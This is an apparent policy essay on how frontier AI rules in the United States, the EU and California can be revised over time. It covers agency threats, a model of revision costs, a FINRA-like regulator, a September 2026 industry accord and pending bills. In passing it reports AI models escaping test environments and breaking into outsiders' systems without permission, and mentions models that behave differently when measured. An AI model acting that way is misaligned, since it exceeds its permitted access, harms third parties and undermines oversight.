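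Old rules also burden companies with obsolete demands. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took about a year to let Amazon test its delivery drones in the United States. By then the approved drones were out of date and Amazon was testing newer designs abroad, according to Democracy Journal's *Fewer Faster Smarter*. Officials should still gather evidence before repealing a rule that looks useless, as adaptive oversight is supposed to do anyway. If nobody has stolen a model's weights for three years, the security rule may be unnecessary, or it may have prevented theft.

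Officials know the least when they write the first version of a rule, and making that version permanent can prevent them from learning more. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) point out in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that researchers and their funders have little reason to study a question the government regards as closed. A known date for the next review gives them a reason to study it.

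Reopening a rule disadvantages the side with fewer resources, though. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups oppose regular reviews because they expect companies to outspend them each time. The same concern applies to AI, where companies have far more money and technical staff than their critics. An independent body that assesses the evidence would reduce the companies' advantage but not remove it.

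### Threats in place of rules

Some legal scholars admire the speech that led to Madison River's payment. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who advised the FTC in 2011 and 2012, uses it as an example of good regulation. Wu argues in *Agency Threats* (2011) that threats by agencies are best justified when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. He uses "threat" to mean any warning letter, official speech or private meeting in which an agency tells companies to expect action if they behave in a certain way.

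Wu argues that an agency that cannot use threats has two poor options in a new industry. It can make law based on poorly understood facts, which will then last for years, or it can do nothing during what may be the critical period. Threats let the agency influence companies now and change its mind later. Wu accepts that informal methods are much harder to justify in mature industries.

The White House's request to OpenAI in June 2026 fits his description well, since it concerned a technology that officials didn't yet understand and ended after 13 days. The letter to Anthropic doesn't count as a threat in his sense, because it was legally binding.

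Brito calls Wu's choice a false dilemma. An agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops or publish a notice of inquiry, and it can abandon a rulemaking if the evidence proves weak. In a true emergency, the Administrative Procedure Act already lets it skip public comment. He thinks a "threat regime" gives too much power to officials who follow no predictable procedure. As an example, he cites a toy company that had to close after the Consumer Product Safety Commission threatened it.

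His objection is weaker when the investigation itself requires a delay. Officials could not have tested GPT-5.6 before its release unless OpenAI had agreed to hold it back, and no rule required OpenAI to do so. But the objection is convincing for later cases. By September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, officials had had three months to write down when they would make such requests.

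Another danger is that a threat meant to be temporary lasts for decades. *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) examines how the FDA dealt with computerised medical devices from the late 1980s onwards. The agency relied on the sort of informal statements that Wu recommends, then left them in place while computing changed radically, until they were outdated and counterproductive. Cortez found that an agency often overcomes this inertia only after a tragedy. He prefers to use threats as a short step towards binding law, and his model is the FCC, which turned its internet principles into regulations in 2010.

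A federal appeals court struck down the main parts of the 2010 regulations in early 2014, and later commissions adopted, repealed and readopted similar ones as the presidency changed hands. An agency can turn a threat into a durable rule only if a statute gives it the power. The FDA also ran into the limits of its statutory power when it finally tried something new. Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* describes the agency's plans to shift attention from products to the firms that make them, and from approval before sale to checks afterwards. The agency ended its main pilot in 2022 and concluded that a full programme would need new legislation.

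The August 2026 framework could end up like the FDA's software policy. Officials have called it a changing document, but no public text gives a date for the next version or for a binding rule to replace it.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and his co-authors propose regulating frontier AI in stages. A government would begin with binding but general principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and let developers decide how to comply. Regulators and independent testers would watch the developers closely, perhaps with some officials working permanently in their offices. As good practice became clearer, the government would replace the principles with specific rules.

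They want some requirements to be specific from the start. A government can already list the information that developers must report about their models, for example. It knows much less about which training data make a model dangerous, so they would leave requirements for data audits general for now. Even a voluntary technical standard can be too specific too early.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say that more detailed rules might be better if any of them is wrong. Most still look reasonable in December 2026, since the risks are changing quickly and companies still invent most of the safety methods. The doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing rules for it. Judging a developer's long safety argument takes experts who can find flaws in it, and CAISI has few. A government with few experts might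 do better with a simple rule that an ordinary inspector can check.

American officials have the discretion that Schuett and his co-authors recommend, but no federal law sets out the general safety principle that should come first. Without that principle, developers have no standard they can argue they have met, and officials don't have to explain why a developer has fallen short.

### How often should officials revise a rule?

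A simple model can help with this question, although its numbers are only an illustration. Let R be the cost of one revision, including the officials' work and the companies' adjustments. Let s be the amount by which the monthly cost of an outdated text rises with each month since its last update. If officials revise every T months, revisions cost R/T a month on average. The cost of staleness climbs from zero to sT before the next revision, so it averages sT/2:

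average monthly cost = R/T + sT/2

Revising more often raises the first term and lowers the second. Their total is lowest when the two are equal, at T = √(2R/s). With R = 18 and s = 1, the best interval between revisions is six months. With s = 4 it is three months, so a text that goes out of date four times as fast needs revising only twice as often.

| Months between revisions | Monthly cost, slow ageing (s = 1) | Monthly cost, fast ageing (s = 4) |
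|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 25.5 |
| 24 | 12.8 | 48.8 |

Officials don't need to find the exact ideal interval between revisions. Revising twice or half as often as the ideal increases the overall burden by only a quarter. Large errors add a much greater burden, especially when the text goes out of date quickly.

Slow drafting adds to the monthly cost however often a text is revised. If a text takes L months to get from the evidence to full effect, it is already L months old when it takes full effect, which adds sL to the monthly cost. At the recent speeds of American agencies, testing, drafting and adjustment take almost nine months. With s = 4, a nine-month delay adds 36 to the minimum of 12, so the delay accounts for three quarters of the total. Cutting the delay to six months would reduce the total by 12, as much as the entire minimum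 without delay. Revising every three months with a nine-month delay would also leave agencies and companies working on about three versions at once.

The model leaves out a good deal. In the model, danger rises smoothly, but Mythos Preview seems to have changed officials' view of cyber risk within weeks, and a scheduled review can fall just before such a jump. The model also assumes that every revision brings the text up to date, but OMB rewrote its memo for political reasons. The cost R may not stay constant either, because companies that expect another change soon may stop investing in compliance. Finally, the model treats secret revisions as being as good as public ones.

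Using one value of s for a whole document is also unrealistic, because a duty to report accidents goes out of date far more slowly than a compute threshold. Putting the two in separate texts lets officials revise the threshold often without reopening the reporting duty.

### Planned adaptation in other fields

Some laws already include a timetable for their own revision. Under this approach, called planned adaptation, a rule specifies in advance who will revise it, when, and on what evidence. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports the discussions at a two-day international conference on the idea in January 2016, which included sessions on self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

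Adaptive oversight is rare in practice. McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes that both promised to reconsider a rule and gathered new evidence for the purpose. Of the 32 initiatives they collected, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five did both. They found six agency promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but couldn't confirm that any review had taken place. Other programmes met only one of the two criteria. The highway safety agency, for instance, studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to change them.

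Presidential instructions did little to help. Jimmy Carter, Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton all told agencies to review their existing regulations, but only Bush's 90-day review in 1992 left a public account of what agencies did. Biden's instruction to keep the AI reporting conditions up to date was similar.

Air quality regulation has the most developed programme of regular review. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Its research staff summarise the science, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. The agency has often missed the deadline, and several reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered them.

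The reviews still changed what the government regulated. Officials first limited all airborne particles because they were worried about visible black smoke. Later studies showed that small particles do more harm, so the agency switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres and then added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles accounts for roughly two thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, so even a late review of such a standard is far more valuable than no review.

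Aviation safety rules change in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. It has made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80%. When an aircraft type has an unsafe defect, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft of that type. It normally takes public comments first, but it can issue an emergency directive immediately.

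On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft the next day and approved an inspection method 18 days later, after which airlines could inspect each aircraft and return it to service. The Commerce Department also took 18 days to lift its controls on Fable 5. But the aviation order was public, covered every operator of the affected aircraft, and stated that aircraft could fly again after an inspection.

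Even a directive issued quickly can fail to address the cause of a problem. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to a similar fault. The directive did not change the flight-control software, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later.

All five programmes in the survey separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. Congress or another outsider usually had to impose this separation, because agencies disliked it. Officials feared looking weak if they kept changing their minds, and some said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. The American AI system lacks this separation, because the NSA director both helps set the cyber threshold and applies it.

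AI differs from these fields in ways that make planned adaptation harder. A five-year or even one-year cycle is too slow for a technology that changes within months. An aircraft type flies for decades, so a directive issued in its tenth year is still useful, but a developer may replace an AI model before investigators finish their report. The best evidence about AI belongs to the companies, whereas university scientists can measure smoke without a factory's permission. Some AI models may also behave differently when they are being measured, which soot does not.

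The aviation method also depends on learning from accidents. That is acceptable when each accident is terrible but limited, whereas it would be a poor way to learn about AI-assisted biological weapons. An AI investigator would therefore have to rely on near misses, such as a model that escapes from a test. The safety board already studies near misses in aviation, but AI companies have more control over who hears about theirs.

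### Modest rules now or panicked rules later

When Trump cancelled the May signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned the order's opponents that they were making a bad bargain. They wrote that the long-run choice is between well-thought-out rules today and rules that are "indiscriminate and panicked later". They expected a serious AI-enabled cyberattack and thought a modest process agreed beforehand would produce a better response than a White House improvising under pressure.

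They also argued that the lack of a process could slow the adoption of AI, because large companies and infrastructure operators may not deploy a new model if they can't tell whether it exposes them to serious risks. They conceded that the order had drawbacks. A developer that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, officials could favor certain companies when choosing the trusted partners, and a voluntary scheme could become the template for a compulsory one.

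The events of 2026 make their prediction of an attack hard to dispute, but their prediction of a bad response only partly fits the past. Cortez's work supports the idea that governments often wait for a disaster before they act. Even so, their response is sometimes good. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974, critics accused the FAA and the White House of resisting the safety board's advice on the problem. Congress responded in 1975 by making the board independent, and that independence is now one of its main strengths. After the painkiller Vioxx was found to have serious side effects, the Institute of Medicine produced 25 careful proposals for monitoring drugs already on sale. In both cases, experts who understood the problem were available when politicians became willing to listen.

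Early rules can also be bad. Schuett and colleagues recount that American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and which many people still found too burdensome. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 report on AI governance, presents the argument that overregulating nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution from other fuels. Regulators had years to think about those rules, so not all of the faults were due to haste.

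In June 2026, the order failed to prevent the abrupt letter to Anthropic, an early test of the claim that a modest process leads to a better response. The order's defenders can fairly reply that the framework didn't exist yet. No similar letter has become public since August, as Frazier and Rozenshtein would predict, but the letters are confidential and four months is a short time.

Opponents of the order can also argue the opposite, that a modest rule makes one made in panic more likely, because a frightened government might find it easier to make an existing review compulsory than to create one. The American record doesn't rule this out. A president could quickly delete the order's clause against licensing, though enforcing whatever replaced it would still require a statute.

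The argument therefore justifies preparation better than it justifies any particular limit on AI models. Officials could agree in advance on how to grade a weakness, who decides what to do about it, and how a company can respond. They would lose little by doing this if no attack came, and they wouldn't need to predict what an attack would look like. Cortez suggests that agencies worried about acting too early experiment with timing rules, and emergency measures are a natural place to start. Officials could suspend something on the first day of an emergency, but the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless they published their reasons for extending it, which would limit how long a mistake made in a panic could last.

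## Moving the power to revise outside the White House

A yearly review, or a suspension that lapses after 30 days, works only if somebody has the authority to change the rule on time. Under the June 2026 order, that authority belongs to the White House and the agencies it directs. The rules for frontier models therefore change when the president's advisers agree to change them, and a new president can abolish them. Industry could revise the rules instead, or a statute could assign the job to a regulator, as the European Union has done and some Americans want Congress to do.

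| Route | Who revises | How fast | Who enforces | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry regulator modelled on FINRA | The body's staff and board, with a government agency's approval | 45 to 240 days after publication | The body, with fines and expulsion | Members weaken their own rules |
| Accord of September 29, 2026 | The companies that signed | No timetable | Nobody | A company ignores it |
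| EU AI Act | The European Commission | About four to seven months after drafting | The Commission, with fines | Officials delay under political pressure |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, on yearly advice | About a year | The state attorney general | Legislators ignore the advice |
| New federal law | An agency, if Congress lets it | Depends on the law | The agency and the courts | Congress never passes it |

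### An industry regulator

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with the industry's help, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal ran as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Technology executives had complained that the government's recent efforts to slow the release of new models were arbitrary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft the plan, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*.

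By August officials were circulating a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art AI models. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. The proposed organisation was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms.

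FINRA can change its rules much faster than most federal agencies can. Its staff draft a change, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then has 45 days to approve the change, reject it or open a longer inquiry, and it must decide within 240 days. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The 240-day limit is less than a third of the 2.4 years that Public Citizen found for an economically significant federal rule.

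FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend, or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a brokerage's business with the public, because federal law requires firms that do such business to belong to FINRA. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members' fees pay for this work, so FINRA can hire specialists without waiting for Congress to approve a budget, unlike CAISI, which has at most $15 million a year.

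A similar arrangement for AI is attractive because engineers who understand the newest models could rewrite a test within weeks, while a government agency checked that the new version wasn't too lenient. But FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm has much influence over it. Only about half a dozen American companies build the most advanced models, and each would help write rules for its closest competitors. They could agree on easy tests, or on tests that only companies with their resources can afford. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones, which helps, but an AI body might struggle to find enough experts who have never worked for a developer.

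An industry body can also miss serious wrongdoing outside its authority. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage many times without discovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business they had no authority to inspect. An AI regulator that checked only models for sale would miss a dangerous one that a company used internally.

Acting in an emergency would be even harder. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't use that much government power unsupervised. A private AI body that wanted to take a model offline within hours might need a federal official to approve the decision the same day, and the SEC has no staff to judge whether a model can break into a power grid.

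On July 23, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration might soon agree on an AI regulator, and that its success would depend on design choices officials were already making. The prediction was too optimistic, at least about the timing, because the draft order stalled inside the administration, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

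The most likely explanation is the disagreement among Trump's advisers that had already delayed the June order. A regulator that companies have to join is much closer to the licensing that David Sacks feared than anything in that order. The draft was also legally weak, because no statute requires AI developers to join such a body, so a president could have created only a voluntary one. FINRA, by contrast, gets its power from the securities laws, and Congress first authorised bodies of its type in 1938.

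The idea may return. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

### The accord of September 29

Trump chose a looser form of self-regulation in September. After a White House meeting with nearly two dozen technology executives, he and six of them signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir attended, according to Leong (2026), in *Trump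 Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, but neither signed.

The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then set up four layers of control:

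| Layer | What it should do | What a stricter rule would add |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | A level of risk at which the company must stop |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Protection from the executives it reports on |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Minimum qualifications and access to models |
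| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and see that problems get fixed | A duty to tell the government about serious failures |

The first layer is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. It also covers training, when a model can already do damage. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outsiders' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

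The accord's structure resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But federal law makes most of these accounting checks compulsory. A public board inspects the audit firms, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

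If a company broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission could still act against it for deceiving customers, and shareholders could sue a listed company over misleading statements. But these remedies apply to false claims about safety, so a company could avoid them by saying openly that it had dropped a control.

One news story from the day of the signing suggests how much the layers depend on the people who run them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from safety staff is supposed to prevent this, and OpenAI had created one in 2024. So the fourth layer wasn't enough, though it was probably already in place, at least on paper.

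The accord contains no thresholds or lists of tests, so it will become outdated slowly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is complying. Technical details would come only from the regular meetings that the companies promised to hold to develop standards and best practices. The companies aren't bound to a schedule for these meetings, and the public has no right to attend. There is also some antitrust risk. Competitors can usually agree on how to test for a danger, but an agreement to delay their products might be illegal unless the government supervised it closely.

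The signers also accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, though they seem to disagree with the White House about how soon. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Even the libertarian Cato Institute had doubts. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

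### A new name and a missing definition

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". He had asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to choose between two names, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

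The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. For now, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "AI", because the order uses the definition of AI that Congress wrote in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) warns that federal language may still diverge from the terms in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

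The part with more lasting importance gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline was November 28, 2026. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

Trump could rename the technology quickly because he was instructing his own staff, but he can't change the statutory definition himself and has asked Congress to adopt his terminology. The statutory definition helps determine which systems and programmes other federal laws cover. A narrower definition could exclude software that those laws cover now, and a broader one could bring in systems that Congress never considered.

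### The European Commission's power to change a number

The European Union has already passed a statute that includes a power to update its rules. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

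Article 51 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to change that threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this through a "delegated act", which amends specified details of a law without a new vote on the whole text. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally takes public comments for four weeks. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change becomes law.

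Excluding drafting, a revision therefore takes about four to seven months. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a threshold would drift by a factor of about two to three in that time, compared with about 70 in the time it takes to issue an average economically significant American rule.

The Act also separates the scientists from the officials who decide, as successful programmes of planned adaptation do. A panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a model it considers dangerous, but the Commission doesn't have to act on the alert or change the threshold. In late 2026 the threshold was still the original 10^25. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing brings more companies over it and gives them a reason to lobby for a higher one. Parliament and the Council can also withdraw the Commission's power to revise the threshold.

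More of the technical detail is in a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it over about ten months with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and finished more than two months late. Its safety chapter covers four main dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers write their own safety frameworks, decide in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, and update the frameworks as their models improve.

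Companies must meet the duties behind the code whether or not they sign it. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The September accord in Washington covers some of the same subjects, but American companies that neglect them risk a large fine only in Europe.

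When the details a statute depends on aren't ready, its rules can be delayed, as happened elsewhere in the Act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. European standards bodies fell behind on the technical standards companies needed to comply, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, and similar ones for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028.

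The Commission couldn't postpone the dates with a delegated act, because it can use such acts only for subjects the statute lists. Parliament and the Council had to amend the law before the original deadline arrived. Drafters of such a statute have to guess which details will need quick changes. The EU's legislators expected the compute threshold to need them, but the first urgent change was to the dates.

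### California's yearly review

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, gives its regulators less freedom. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

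Every year the California Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions still fit the technology. It looks at scientific evidence, international standards, federal law, and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less compute than the threshold should be relevant to that review.

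The department can only recommend a change, and the legislature has to pass it. A bill based on the January report would probably reach the governor in the autumn of 2027 and take effect at the start of 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. So even with yearly reviews, a new threshold would take effect about a year after the report at best. Requiring legislation protects companies from a department that wants to expand its own powers, but it also gives them a second chance to block an update that the evidence supports.

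SB 53 allows faster updates to large developers' own safety frameworks. Developers must review these frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a significant change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature. It can also weaken its promises, as long as it explains the change publicly and still meets the law's general requirements.

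SB 53 might not keep its current form for long, because Congress can override state laws. Trump can't override them with an executive order, but in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Less than two months after signing the accord, Amodei set out what he thought should follow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed a federal law for the leading developers with five main elements:

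- compulsory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

He opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his September call for a slowdown, but they may not accept every detail of the November plan.

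The accord already includes outside testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have long given government testers access voluntarily. The power to block training would be new. Export controls let officials restrict who uses a finished model, but they are a poor basis for stopping a domestic company from training one on its own computers.

The proposed wait would apply before the stage that most worries Amodei, when AI speeds up the development of its successors. How much it would slow development depends on how often it applies. Anthropic released new versions of its main model about 75 days apart in 2026. If every version had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, and the company could do nothing useful in the meantime, each cycle would take 135 to 165 days, roughly twice as long. The actual slowdown would be much smaller, because the wait would apply only to much stronger models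 and staff could continue other work. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and Sacks's idea of a "step-change" has the same problem.

According to *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios article, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. His suspicion isn't unreasonable. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so Anthropic could afford them more easily than a new competitor. Companies have also sometimes asked for regulation mainly to keep others out.

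But the details of the plan don't fit the accusation well. The wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, and would give the others time to catch up. Congress could also exempt small developers, as California does for its heaviest duties. The accusation applies at least as well to the arrangement that Sacks praised in September, in which six companies promised to write their own standards in private meetings. A regulator with its own staff and published rules would be harder, though not impossible, for the industry to control.

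### The bills before Congress

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some proposals go much further than Amodei's. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence, pausing the development of advanced AI and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, 2026, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*). Six days later, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, so any law that used the term would have to define it very carefully.

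Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents the bill as the work of leading progressives. The bill has little chance in a Congress where even milder measures have stalled. A new department would also take years to staff. It might be worth having eventually, but Congress could give the same powers to an existing agency much sooner.

Two narrower bills have sponsors from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act, from July, would give the government a statutory way to stop a dangerous model, so officials wouldn't need to stretch export law as they did with Fable 5. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. A company that refused would face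 a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and the sponsors would have to start again.

### What a statute adds, and how long it takes

A statute would put an AI regulator in the strongest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power, where the president acts with Congress's approval. Officials could then demand a model for testing, keep it until they finished, and fine a developer that refused. Congress could also fund testers, which an executive order can't do.

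A new president would need Congress to repeal such a law, whereas Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature. The president could still appoint officials who enforced the law weakly or ask for a smaller budget, so a statute doesn't guarantee the same policy after an election. But the duties would remain in force, and a company that ignored them would risk enforcement under a later president.

Writing a good updating power into law is harder in the United States than in Europe. Since 2024, courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to say explicitly that the agency may change the threshold, and on what grounds. Congress also couldn't let one chamber block a change by objecting, as the European system does. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a measure through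 both houses and presenting it to the president. If the law didn't specify a procedure, the agency would usually have to go through notice and comment for every update, which could easily take two years or more.

Congress has solved a similar problem in drug law. Chemists who make illegal drugs can alter a molecule slightly so that the new substance isn't on the government's list. In 1984 Congress therefore let the attorney general ban a new drug temporarily, after 30 days' notice, to avoid an imminent danger to the public. The temporary ban now lasts two years and can be extended once, by a year, while officials go through the slower process of banning the drug permanently. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

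A frontier AI law could work the same way. An agency that found that dangerous models fell below a threshold could lower it on 30 days' notice, and the new threshold would expire unless a full rulemaking confirmed it. This would be faster than the European procedure, and companies would know from the start how long a hasty decision could last. It would work less well for judging whether a model is dangerous, because testers can measure a model's capabilities far less reliably than a laboratory can identify a molecule.

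The main drawback of a statute is how long it takes to pass and take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in the meantime, and legislators had to add most of the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, over five years after the proposal. California was quicker. Its legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and the governor signed it that September, but legislators had already spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill that he vetoed.

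These delays do less damage if the statute includes a fast way to update it, because the slow process then happens only once. A law that takes three years to pass but can then be changed within a month could still serve its purpose for decades. The danger is in the three years before the law passes, and in the possibility that Congress settles on a weak law and then considers the matter closed.

Britain's government could probably legislate faster, since it usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, but it is seeking an international agreement first. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. According to Business Quarter,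 Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

Negotiating before legislating makes some sense, because the most capable models come from the United States and China, and a British law would apply to them only when companies offered them in Britain. But while Burnham negotiates, the UK's AI Security Institute relies on developers' goodwill for access. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from the institute, the institute had no legal right to demand them.
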